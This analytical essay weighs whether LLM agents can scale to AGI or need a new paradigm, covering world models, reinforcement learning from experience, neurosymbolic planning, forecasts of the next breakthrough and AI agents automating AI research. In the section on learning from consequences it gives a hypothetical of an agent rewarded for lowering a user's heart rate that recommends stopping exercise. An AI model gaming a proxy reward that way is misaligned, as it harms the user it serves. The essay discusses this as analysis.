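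| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere | 15% | 80% |
| The same with a box | 10% | 65% |

Octo had already trained on over a million recorded movements before Assran and colleagues adapted it to this kind of robot arm, whereas the robot training stage of V-JEPA 2 used about 23,000.

Comparing V-JEPA 2 with Cosmos, which generates video, tests LeCun's point about pixels more directly. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action and never moved the cup or the box to its place. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and, in the same laboratory, succeeded 80% of the time with the cup and 50% with the box. Because Cosmos was so slow, it evaluated only a tenth as many candidate actions per round, which may explain part of the difference.

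There is also some evidence that text adds little to predicting physical events. In a test on kitchen videos, a model gets five guesses at what the person will do a second later. V-JEPA 2 scored 39.7%, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system, which used a language model with about 8 billion weights. A version of V-JEPA 2 with only 300 million weights scored 32.7%.

The robot results are less impressive as planning. People had already divided the pick-and-place tasks into parts by supplying three photographs (the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the final position), and the software moved from one to the next after a fixed number of steps. People also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that predictions get worse the further ahead they extend, because errors accumulate. LeCun has long criticized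 LLMs for the same problem, because they generate one token after another.

AMI Labs says it aims to build AI that understands the world, has persistent memory, can reason and plan, and is controllable and safe. It plans to work with manufacturers, biomedical companies and robot makers, and eventually to build a "universal world model". The News International found no release date for that model. The company raised $1.03 billion in its first large funding round, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said that the project starts with fundamental research and can't release a product in three months. He also predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money.

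### Whether LLMs already have world models

The usual reply to LeCun is that predicting text well may require a model of what the text is about. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The network evidently learned a model of the board and used it to predict moves. The researchers could read the position of the discs from its internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different position, its predictions changed to moves that were legal in the new position.

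Keyon Vafa and colleagues found in 2024 that such models can be badly flawed. They trained a transformer on taxi routes in Manhattan, and it gave nearly perfect directions. But the street map implied by its answers contained streets that don't exist, and when the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to about 67%. So good predictions don't prove that a network has learned a coherent model. Still, the Othello result refutes the claim that predicting tokens can never produce one. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 go further, because the model had to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by acting in them, although those worlds are tiny and contain no real physics.

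LeCun's alternative also resembles LLMs in some ways. V-JEPA 2's encoder and predictor are both transformers, and the robot version predicts a sequence one step at a time. Assran and colleagues attached the encoder to a language model and got the best results for a model of that size on several video question-answering tests. They also improved the encoder by familiar means, using more video, more weights, longer training and longer, higher-resolution clips. Together, these changes raised its average accuracy on six recognition tests by 4 points, to 88.2%.

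The size of this change depends on what the world model does in the system. An LLM agent could call one as a tool to predict what a robot arm will do, which would be a small modification by any of the usual criteria. LeCun wants the world model to do the planning. Such a system might still consist of transformers and fit Matthew Barnett's list of parts, but most of what researchers know about prompting LLMs, forecasting their skills and monitoring their written reasoning would no longer apply. It would therefore be a new kind of system by the criterion of how much existing knowledge carries over.

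Whether AGI needs either version depends partly on how AGI is defined. The Forecasting Research Institute's test, for example, leaves out physical work. But supporters of world models expect them to help with office work too. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* gives the example of launching in a new market, where an agent would have to break a vague goal into steps and foresee their effects. V-JEPA 2's tests with blocks, cups and kitchens don't show whether world models help with this kind of work.

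### Silver and Sutton on learning from consequences

In their April 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero at DeepMind, and Sutton, who helped found modern reinforcement learning, argue that AI is using up what it can learn from human data. An agent can gain abilities that people already have by imitating them, but to discover something better, it has to act and observe the results. They criticize how agents are trained, from the initial reliance on human text to the fact that learning stops at release, but don't particularly object to the design of the network.

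Sutton and his colleague Andrew Barto described one way to learn from consequences, temporal-difference learning, in the 1980s. The agent keeps an estimate V(s) of how much reward it can expect from situation s. When it acts, receives reward r and arrives in a new situation s′, it corrects the estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

The number α sets the size of the correction, and γ reduces the value of rewards further in the future. If a chess program rates a position as even but rates itself as losing two moves later, it can lower its estimate of the earlier position before the game ends, and nobody has to tell it what a good move is. According to Transformer, researchers only later realised that the brain's dopamine system uses the same algorithm.

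Developers already use reinforcement learning on LLMs, so it helps to set out what Silver and Sutton would change.

| | Reinforcement learning now used on LLMs | What Silver and Sutton propose |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Many separate tasks that developers choose | One long stream that may last for years |
| Reward | A program's check, or a grade from a person or model | Measured effects in the world, such as a user's heart rate or exam results |
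| End of learning | Normally at release | Never |
| Reasoning | Mostly in human language | In whatever form works best, including predictions of what an action will cause |

Silver and Sutton count human feedback as experience only when it reports a consequence of what the agent did. If someone eats a cake made from the agent's recipe and reports that it was dry, that counts. A grade from someone who has only read the recipe is an opinion and doesn't count, because the agent can't learn anything from it that the reader doesn't already believe about baking.

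Sutton went further in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that September. He said that an LLM learns to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen, and that it has no goal in the world outside the text. Patel answered that imitation could give an agent a good starting point for learning from experience. Sutton's description fits a base model much better than a current coding agent. When such an agent's program fails its tests during training, training adjusts the weights in response to a consequence of the agent's own action.

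The best results for learning from experience can also be read both ways. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in chess and Go without training on human games, but it could play millions of games against itself, with exact rules and a clear winner. The essay's main example is AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving theorems, which started with about 100,000 human-written proofs and then generated around 100 million more. AlphaProof combines AlphaZero's method with a pretrained language model, so it supports adding experience to an LLM at least as much as it supports starting again without one.

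Outside games and mathematics, consequences arrive slowly. An agent that plans a company's move into a new market might wait a year to learn whether the plan worked, and it can't try a thousand versions. Quicker, easily measured substitutes for the final outcome are easy to exploit. For example, an agent rewarded for lowering its user's heart rate could recommend that the user stop exercising. Silver and Sutton suggest that user feedback could adjust which measurements count, which would bring back human judgment, though after the agent has acted.

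An LLM agent that kept learning from such rewards would have the same parts as today's agents and share a recent ancestor with them. Whether it counts as the same kind of system depends on how safely its weights can change during use. A system that learned everything from its own actions, with no human text, would share little with LLMs beyond deep learning, so it would be a new kind of system even if it used transformers.

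### Fifty hours and 200 million miles

People learn new skills from far less practice than machines do, and critics often take this as a sign that machines lack something basic. When a writer for Transformer learned to drive in Florida, the law required 50 hours of supervised practice. Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's system has driven about 130,000 times as far on real roads alone.

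That ratio overstates the gap in learning. A learner of sixteen has spent perhaps 88,000 waking hours looking at moving objects, judging distances and guessing what other people will do. Waymo's 200 million miles amount to about 6.7 million hours, which is only about 75 times the learner's waking hours, and evolution also prepared the learner's brain.

Most of those miles were also not lessons in how to drive. Waymo's cars covered many of them while carrying passengers, after the system was already competent. A company needs a very long record just to show that its cars are safe. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that at the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, it takes

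−ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no deadlier than human drivers. A teenager who passes a driving test has shown nothing of the kind.

Even with these corrections, people probably do learn faster. But driving is weak evidence for Silver and Sutton's view, because Waymo's system is not an LLM and learns partly from experience. If it needs too much practice, more experience alone would not solve that problem.

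The evidence fits LeCun's view better. After training on a million hours of video, V-JEPA 2 needed only 62 hours of robot data to learn to control a robot arm. Learned world models have also reduced the practice needed to learn games. In 2021, Weirui Ye and colleagues introduced EfficientZero, which learns to predict the effects of its moves and plans with those predictions. After two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, its median score was 109% of a human tester's. The deep Q network, which had no such model, had needed weeks of play per game.

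It is less clear how much learning efficiency matters for reaching AGI. If a company trains an inefficient learner once and copies it, the cost per user can still be low, but this doesn't hold for skills as specific to one setting as Patel's macrophage task.

### Marcus and the Tower of Hanoi

Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data and tend to fail outside it. In Communications of the ACM he traces the argument partly to an experiment with seven-month-old babies. After hearing invented sentences with a pattern, such as "ga ti ga", the babies could tell whether sentences made of new syllables followed it, which standard networks of the time could not do. Marcus concluded that people have rules with variables (any syllable, another syllable, the first one again), and that a network without them can only resemble reliable reasoning.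 He proposes a neurosymbolic hybrid that would supply such rules explicitly.

The study he relies on most is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on puzzles whose difficulty the researchers could adjust without changing the rules. In one of these, the Tower of Hanoi, only one disc may move at a time, and never onto a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles its length. The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked the list. Each model made 25 attempts at each size and could use up to 64,000 tokens.

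The researchers compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, such as DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Ordinary models did as well or better on the easiest puzzles and reasoning models did better on harder ones, but beyond a certain size both failed almost completely. Three details make the failure more interesting:

- As puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.
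- Including the correct algorithm in the prompt did not help.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs, but went wrong before the fiftieth with twelve.

The Claude results that Marcus stresses, under 80% with seven discs and almost nothing with eight, can't be explained by occasional slips. Seven discs take 127 moves and eight take 255. If the chance of a slip were the same at every move, a model that solved 80% of the smaller towers would solve

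0.8^(255/127) ≈ 64%

of the larger ones. Something else must have changed between seven and eight discs.

Critics suggested that the models were reacting to limits on their output. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that the models were partly aware of those limits, that some puzzles had no solution, and that the number of moves is a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty. Its human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus dismisses it as a joke full of errors, but its points still need to be checked, regardless of who wrote them.

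The complaint about output limits is partly right. At about ten tokens per move, a tower of 13 discs needs roughly 80,000 tokens, so no model could have written a full solution within the limit. A tower of eight needs only about 2,500, so the limit did not force any model to fail there. The models may still have cut their answers short because they had learned to avoid very long lists. The complaint about impossible puzzles is correct for another game in the study, in which pairs of people cross a river, because six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat for three. But the models already failed with three pairs, who can cross in 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few examples of that puzzle, which supports Marcus's claim about training data.

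Marcus accepts that many people also fail with eight discs. He answers that AGI should combine human flexibility with a computer's reliability, and that nobody wants an AGI that makes arithmetic mistakes. That is reasonable, but it is a higher standard than matching skilled people.

### A robot that plans with symbols

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared two designs for simulated robot arms playing the Tower of Hanoi with blocks. One was π0, a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. The researchers trained it further on 300 demonstrations, half of them complete three-block games.

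The other design was neurosymbolic. It learned from only 50 demonstrations of single stacking moves, labeled by people. Software used these to work out what each action requires and changes, and wrote the result in PDDL, a language for planning problems. A conventional planning program then found a sequence of moves, and small neural networks located the blocks and moved the arm.

The researchers also tested π0 by giving it a perfect plan one step at a time. The table includes a rough calculation of how each system would do if every move had the same independent chance of success as a single move on its own. A game takes seven moves with three blocks and fifteen with four.

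| | π0, one instruction | π0, perfect plan | Neurosymbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single move, measured | 87% | 60% | 99% |
| Three blocks, calculated | 38% | 3% | 93% |
| Three blocks, measured | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Four blocks, calculated | 12% | 0% | 86% |
| Four blocks, measured | 0% | 0% | 78% |

The headline comparison of 95% with 34% is therefore weak evidence about symbolic reasoning. The difference in success rates on single moves is enough to account for the gap, though this calculation is only approximate because π0 tended either to fail early or to finish. Duggan and colleagues report that π0 failed mainly because it missed its grasps, not because it lost track of the sequence. A perfect plan should have helped if the lack of a plan had been the problem, but π0 completed no games when given one.

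The four-block game is better evidence for Marcus. Neither version of π0 had trained on it, and both repeated the opening of the three-block game, putting the first block on the wrong platform. The version with a perfect plan did this even though its instruction named the right platform. The planning program needed only the new starting position. Marcus is too generous when he says the study shows that such models work fine on small versions of the puzzle and break down on larger ones, since 34% on the smallest version is a poor result. He grants that the neurosymbolic system is purpose-built and says he would prefer a general one that could work out what each situation requires.

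The neurosymbolic design took 0.85 megajoules to train, about one-eightieth of the 68.5 used for π0. The π0 figure excludes the energy that went into the model before the study.

Other experiments support adding symbolic methods to robots. *NS-VLA* (2026) reports 60% success against 40% over 100 trials with a real arm. *SkipVLA* (2026) added classical planning to two existing models, improved their success on three real tasks, and cut energy use by 29% for one model and 52% for the other. All these tasks have clear rules and few objects, the conditions in which planning programs have always done best.

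### What changes when the model writes code

An agent with a code interpreter already has explicit symbols, variables and rules, and a program of about five lines can solve the Tower of Hanoi for any number of discs. One reader reported in a comment under Marcus's column that Gemini 2.5 Flash had produced a correct solution and working code for eight discs. Marcus had already written that models can, in the best case, make up for their weaknesses with code, "but even this is not reliable".

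The models in Apple's study failed mostly at execution, since they did no better when given the algorithm. An interpreter takes over execution completely, but the model still has to recognise that a program would help, describe the situation correctly and write the program. The relevant evidence for those steps is how often agents' programs work, which depends on the quality of the model.

Duggan and colleagues tested something close to this by giving GPT-5 the rules and pictures of the start and the goal, then asking for a plan. Its plans were optimal in 84% of 50 cases, while two small open models produced no valid plans. The researchers conclude that such models are not reliable planners. But if the neurosymbolic robot's motor skills had carried out GPT-5's plans, the combined system would have completed roughly 80% of three-block games, much closer to 95% than to 34%.

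*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) divides the work better between a model and a planning program. The model processes images and text, identifies the relevant facts and writes them in PDDL, and the program then plans the actions. This system completed 94.5% to 99.5% of household tasks in one simulator and 90.3% to 97.8% in another. A small model with the planner was more reliable than a much larger model without it.

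That result supports Marcus's claim that symbols help, and it shows that adding them requires little change, since the planner is a tool that the agent can call without a new network. The general system he asks for, which works out what each occasion requires, sounds much like Astra writing a route finder for one game and a combat program for the next. If Marcus means only that symbols must be available to the agent, developers have already made that small modification. He may instead mean that symbols must be inside the network or control it. That would be a new kind of system, but none of these experiments shows that it is necessary.

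Agents are weakest at judgments such as whether a client will accept a settlement. Explicit symbols have no obvious advantage in these judgments, because nobody can state the rules for making them.

### Sutskever's age of research

Ilya Sutskever, who now runs his own laboratory, agrees that something is missing but doesn't say what. He describes 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. Transformer quotes him as saying that it is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". His doubts carry more weight than those of a lifelong critic because he made his name partly by showing how well scaling works.

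Sutskever's main complaint is that models generalise much worse than people. In an interview with Patel in November 2025, he described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Sutskever expects the second to have the better career, and he said models are like a more extreme version of the first. This would explain why they do so well on benchmarks but still make puzzling mistakes at work.

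The critics' remedies are hard to reconcile. Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues that general methods which use ever more computing eventually beat systems with human knowledge built in, such as hand-written rules. LeCun thinks most learning comes from watching, and once called reinforcement learning "the cherry on the cake". An AGI could need several of these parts, but the critics' agreement that LLMs are not enough is weaker evidence for any particular replacement than one might expect from the number of famous critics.

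Transformer itself concludes that there is little hard evidence that scaling will soon stop working. Sutskever's two ages also overlap, since OpenAI's training of o1 to reason at length was a research idea that came during the age of scaling. His view would gain support if capability levelled off while companies kept multiplying their computing power. Epoch's index showed no such levelling off up to September 2026, although it can't separate the effect of more computing power from that of new ideas.

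## If a new paradigm is needed: how soon it could come, and whether agents could find it

People who agree with Yann LeCun that LLM agents will never become AGI often conclude that AGI is far off. That follows only if a new kind of system would take a long time to find and develop. Scott Alexander tried to estimate how long it would take in May 2026, in the Astral Codex Ten essay that contains his evolutionary tree of AI designs.

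### Alexander's estimate

Alexander relies on Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably last. The transformer was nine years old when he wrote, so he expects to wait about nine more years for an equally revolutionary advance. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, he expects to wait sixteen. He also gives a 25% chance that the waits will be no longer than three and five years, respectively. So even someone who thinks AGI needs a change that large should take seriously a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s, about when many believers in LLMs expect it.

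The essay has no formula, but a simple one reproduces its numbers. Assume that the present is a random moment in the era between two advances, so that the fraction of the era already past is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If t years have passed, the era will last more than s further years only if that fraction is below t/(t + s). So

P(wait > s) = t/(t + s).

The chance is one half when s = t, so the median wait is t. There is a 25% chance that the wait is under t/3 and a 25% chance that it is over 3t. Alexander doesn't mention the long waits. For an advance as big as the transformer, the formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years.

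The result depends heavily on which past advance the missing one has to match:

| As big a change as | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years | 71% |
| Chat training (2022) | 4 years | 16 months | 4 years | 12 years | 56% |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years | 36% |
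| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | about 5 years | 16 years | 48 years | 24% |
| The multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 years | about 20 years | 59 years | 177 years | 8% |

LeCun's view fits the transformer row. Gary Marcus wants a bigger departure, so his view is closer to the row below. Someone who thinks agents need only one more advance like reasoning training is hardly a sceptic, because reasoning training didn't change the network's architecture. The formula gives a small chance of AGI soon only under the assumption that the field has been on the wrong track since the 1960s.

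Even the deep-learning row has a median of 2042, which is earlier than the dates the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters gave for AGI of any kind. One participant in an online debate on this subject similarly argues that people should plan for 2040 or even 2055 as real dates rather than dismiss them as fantasy. Hardly anyone had heard of LLMs seven years before that comment.

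### What the formula leaves out

The formula's percentages are right on average, but they are little help in judging any particular year. Modern deep learning arrived 43 years after the multi-layer perceptron. Someone who predicted each year in between that the wait would end within a third of the time already elapsed would have been wrong through 1999 and right from 2000 on. A quarter of the predictions would have come true, as the formula implies, but the formula would have given the same one-in-four chance in 1970 as in 2005.

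People in 2026 can also base forecasts on much more than the transformer's age. Alexander expects faster progress than Lindy's Law suggests because the number of AI researchers has grown at a pace no other science has matched, and because AI will increasingly do research itself. He answers the objection that the easy discoveries come first by arguing that fields usually attract more researchers as they age, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites research that supports this pattern, showing that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort to sustain steady progress. But the same finding implies that advances would come more slowly if funding for AI research stopped growing.

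A more serious problem is that the next big advance may not be the one AGI needs. Alexander estimates the chance that *a* paradigm as revolutionary as the transformer will arrive within a given time, then treats this as the chance of getting *the* paradigm that AGI requires. A new method could transform robotics, for example, without giving agents what they lack. If the next such advance has an even chance of being the right one, the 36% chance within five years drops to 18%, or slightly more because two such advances could arrive in that time.

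Inventions also take time to become useful. The transformer appeared in 2017 and ChatGPT in 2022. Alexander thinks companies spent most of those five years scaling up and wouldn't have to do so again. If someone invented a new paradigm in 2030, he thinks any large AI company willing to bet on it could quickly train a model the size of a human brain. LSTMs, the transformer's predecessors, offer some support for his view. Researchers published the design in 1997, but it had its greatest success in the 2010s, once there were fast enough chips and enough data.

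However, manufacturers have since designed chips around transformers, and AI companies have collected data and training methods that suit language models. A system that learned from video or from its own actions would need different data and training methods. It would also have to overtake LLM agents, which would have kept improving in the meantime. A two-year lag between invention and use lowers the chance of having a transformer-sized advance in use within five years from 36% to 25%, and a five-year lag lowers it to zero.

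Alexander has another argument, which doesn't depend on Lindy's Law. As long as scaling LLMs keeps producing results, he thinks companies won't risk much on alternatives. If LLMs stall, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try existing proposals, and then he expects progress to continue from the same point at the same rate. So he would forecast AI by extrapolating from LLMs even if LLMs never reach AGI.

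This assumes that one of the existing proposals works, and their supporters disagree about which. It also fits badly with his first estimate. If companies neglect alternatives until LLMs stall, the search for a new paradigm doesn't really begin until then, and the years before the stall shouldn't count towards the wait. (In practice they haven't neglected alternatives entirely, since investors gave LeCun's start-up over a billion dollars.)

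An example with made-up inputs shows how much of Alexander's conclusion survives these objections. Suppose a sceptic gives LLM agents only a 10% chance of reaching AGI by 2036. Assume that a transformer-sized advance would take two years to develop, so it has to arrive within eight years, for which the formula gives 8/17, or 47%. Assume also an even chance that it is the right one. Then the sceptic's probability of AGI by 2036 should be about

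0.10 + 0.90 × 0.47 × 0.5 ≈ 31%.

That is three times the chance from LLM agents alone. A sceptic could reasonably use lower numbers, but would need a reason other than the failings of LLMs.

### Agents that help to replace themselves

LLM agents that fall short of AGI might still help design the system that reaches it. The calculation so far has left out this possibility by treating the agents and the new paradigm as rivals.

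In an online debate about whether LLMs are the right kind of algorithm, one commenter describes how LLMs could develop a better one. In this scenario, companies scale LLMs up to training runs of about 10²⁹ operations, near the size that Epoch thinks feasible by 2030. The resulting LLMs are clunky and unsuitable for many purposes, but "barely sufficient" to develop a better architecture within another year or two. The commenter uses "LLM" to mean the whole system around the model, including software that lets the model generate new training problems and retrain its successors on them. Such a system could imitate many better learning algorithms, at an unreasonable cost that companies might still be able to pay.

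The commenter claims only that no known argument rules this out. The opposing sceptic expects LLMs to level off first, but admits to much less confidence than LeCun or Marcus. In a related discussion, a sceptic considers what a billion artificial copies of Ilya Sutskever would do. The sceptic says the two sides disagree less than it seems if the copies would invent a new paradigm, but that the old disagreement remains if they would just build more training environments for LLMs.

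For the indirect route to work, agents must be good enough at research to speed it up substantially but not good enough to count as AGI. Two sceptics, Tsvi and Steven Byrnes, think LLMs are bad at forming deep new concepts. A new paradigm probably needs such concepts, so agents may not be able to supply its central idea.

But people could supply the ideas while agents did the rest. If agents do a share p of the work k times faster than people, and the remaining work takes as long as before, research speeds up by a factor of

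1 / (1 − p + p/k).

If agents did 80% of the work ten times faster, research as a whole would go about 3.6 times faster. If the wait for a new paradigm shrank in proportion, nine years would become two and a half. The overall speedup could never exceed 5 times, however fast the agents got, because people would still do a fifth of the work at the old speed. Experiments also need computing power, and a faster researcher with the same number of chips soon has to wait for them to be free.

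### Altman's bet on another architecture

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested something like this route. Marcus's *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* reported in March 2026 that Altman said he would bet "there is another new architecture to find", with a gain as big as the transformer's over LSTMs. Marcus calls this a significant retreat from Altman's earlier claim that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. He also lists Elon Musk's admission that xAI was "not built right" and Meta's delay of a model as signs that insiders are losing faith in pure scaling, though neither is obviously about architecture.

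The remark probably comes from a talk on 14 February at TreeHacks, a student hackathon at Stanford. A viewer's outline of the video that Marcus linked to matches two of the quotations in The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026). According to the viewer, someone asked which area of AI was as underrated as OpenAI had been in 2016, and Altman suggested looking for a new architecture, adding that models were finally smart enough to help.

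In the same talk, according to The Stanford Daily, Altman told students that AGI would exist by the time the second-years among them graduated, in about two years. Marcus's headline goes further than the quotation, because Altman could believe that a better architecture exists without believing that AGI requires one. He may have been counting on the new architecture to meet his two-year date, but nothing he is reported to have said implies this.

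Altman's later comments also count against Marcus's reading. In another talk at Stanford, he said that betting against LLM scaling "feels quite misguided", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. He argued that LLMs can discover new knowledge, citing an OpenAI model that had disproved a mathematical conjecture people had long failed to resolve. But he conceded that LLMs "seem much worse than people" at very long tasks that require a lot of judgment, and searching for a new architecture is surely such a task.

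### How much AI research agents can do

Anthropic and OpenAI report rapid progress in automating their own research. Anthropic stated in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. In the same month, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI used the term for a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities.

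Neither figure shows that agents can find new research directions, because an agent could do most of a laboratory's work without contributing to the few decisions that determine what the laboratory discovers.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this more directly, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the main question from an unpublished paper, without showing it the paper, and asked the paper's authors to review the agent's work. The agent couldn't find the answer online, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question. The study used two questions, one about the personas that LLMs adopt and how far people can control them, and one about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given an unfamiliar kind of data.

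Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and rented chips for experiments. The authors scored the finished papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, and both scores are rejections.

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed collaborators beforehand, and most expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents also started with hypotheses similar to the human authors' first ones.

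What went wrong was mostly a matter of judgment:

- They gave up promising ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration and settled on a method after five. Both had dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours.
- They drew conclusions that were too broad. The agent working on tables tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, one of the paper's authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.
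- They responded to criticism by adding caveats. In about fifteen rounds of review by a copy of the model, neither paper was ever good enough to accept, but the agents narrowed their claims instead of reconsidering their approach.
- They left more than half of their model budget unspent, although they could see how much remained and knew that their papers fell short.

Giving up early would especially hurt an agent searching for a new paradigm. Neural networks did worse than other methods on many tasks for decades, so an agent that dropped every idea after a failed small test would have dropped neural networks too.

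The study covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Peer review is also unreliable. When NeurIPS, where the human authors had submitted their work, assigned some submissions to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. But the agents' scores weren't close to acceptance. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, failed in much the same ways on one of the questions, so the harness probably didn't cause the failures. Neither model is the strongest now available, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer ones.

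It is less clear how much this failure matters for finding a new architecture. Agents do much better when a program can score the result. Kirgis and colleagues describe experiments in which agents beat people at speeding up the training of a small language model. A program can also score a new architecture, at least in part. An agent could propose thousands of designs, train a small model with each, and keep those with the lowest loss. This would require little of the judgment that the agents lacked.

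Such a search could easily miss the right design, though. The transformer's advantage over LSTMs grew with scale, so a comparison of small models would have understated it. And if LLMs lack the ability to keep learning, or to generalise as people do, loss on text may be the wrong thing to measure. Someone would first have to devise a test for the missing ability, which again requires judgment.

The AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts, so a model may be able to recognise poor research before it can do good research. This offers some hope, because developers could then use its verdicts as a reward in training. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

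### Whether the feedback loop can sustain itself

If agents improve AI research and the research produces better agents, progress could keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues work out when this would happen. In their model, A is the efficiency of algorithms, which is how little computing it takes to train a system with given capabilities. C is those capabilities, and Ȧ is the rate at which A improves. An elasticity ε is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress in algorithms accelerates without any increase in people or computing if

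ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1.

The first term is the effect of past discoveries on the pace of new ones, which tends to be below 1 because ideas get harder to find. The product is the feedback loop through AI. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the first term is 0.6, that making algorithms 1% more efficient raises capability by 0.5%, and that 1% more capability speeds up research by 0.6%. The total is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so growth gradually slows. If 1% more capability sped up research by 1% instead, the total would be 1.1, and growth would accelerate.

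From the little data available, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would require each extra point on Epoch's index to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a factor of about 2.4, while 15% compounds to about 4. They stress that both estimates are very uncertain and that the effect seems to be getting stronger, so they don't rule out that AI will soon cross the 15% threshold.

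Even full automation of research might not be enough, according to their model. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than people would design still better machines, causing an intelligence explosion. But the explosion doesn't follow if discoveries get harder fast enough, or if experiments have to wait for computing power. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds a delay to a similar model, because a better algorithm speeds up research only after a company has trained a new system with it and started using that system.

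The 9% is weak evidence against the indirect route to AGI, because that route doesn't need such an explosion. One discovery as important as the transformer could be enough, and agents could help people make it even if the loop never kept accelerating by itself.

A loop above the threshold wouldn't guarantee a new paradigm either. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making algorithms more efficient, from broad ones that matter for the rest of the economy. Agents could get very good at making LLMs cheaper to train while remaining poor at judging a legal settlement. If LLMs are the wrong kind of system for AGI, such agents would rapidly improve LLMs without necessarily finding a replacement.

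### Would this prove the believers in current agents right?

If a group of LLM agents worked out a design with no language model in it in 2031, and a company trained it and got the first AGI in 2032, believers in LLMs could say that current agents led to AGI, and sceptics could say that AGI needed a new paradigm.

Who is right depends on whether a system that agents build counts as part of those agents. Arguably, it does. When Astra wrote a route finder for one of ARC Prize's games, it was fair to credit Astra with the tool, because no person had supplied its contents. By the same reasoning, the agents of 2031 deserve credit for the new design.

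But an agent that builds a new system isn't necessarily the same kind of system. Engineers have long used existing computers to design new ones, yet a microchip isn't a small modification of a vacuum tube. A better test is whether the system still works when the language model is removed. Astra's route finder can't play an unfamiliar game without the LLM. The AGI of 2032 would work as well as before if the LLM agents that designed it were removed, so it should count as a separate system. The test would be harder to apply to a design in which a language model and a new component each did half of the work.

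The answer differs across the four readings of the claim that current agents could scale to AGI:

| Reading | If the new AGI counts as part of the agents that built it | If it counts as a separate system |
|---|---|---|
| Possible in principle | True | Not affected, since it concerns what LLM agents could be |
| With unlimited resources | True | Still open |
| With real resources | True | Still open, since LLM agents might have got there a few years later |
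| First arrival | True | False |

On the stricter count, the believers would be wrong about which kind of system reached AGI first, as the sceptics had said, but perhaps right about when. Sceptics who had inferred that AGI was decades away would have made a serious mistake.

The optimist's written claim set out earlier would fail in this scenario, even though AGI arrived before the deadline of 31 December 2032, because it allows only more training of existing kinds and general improvements to the harness, not a wholly new design. An optimist who expects agents to invent their successor should therefore make that a separate written claim, with its own date and a rule for how much people may contribute. For instance, the rule could require evidence in the agents' logs that an agent proposed the central idea before any person did.
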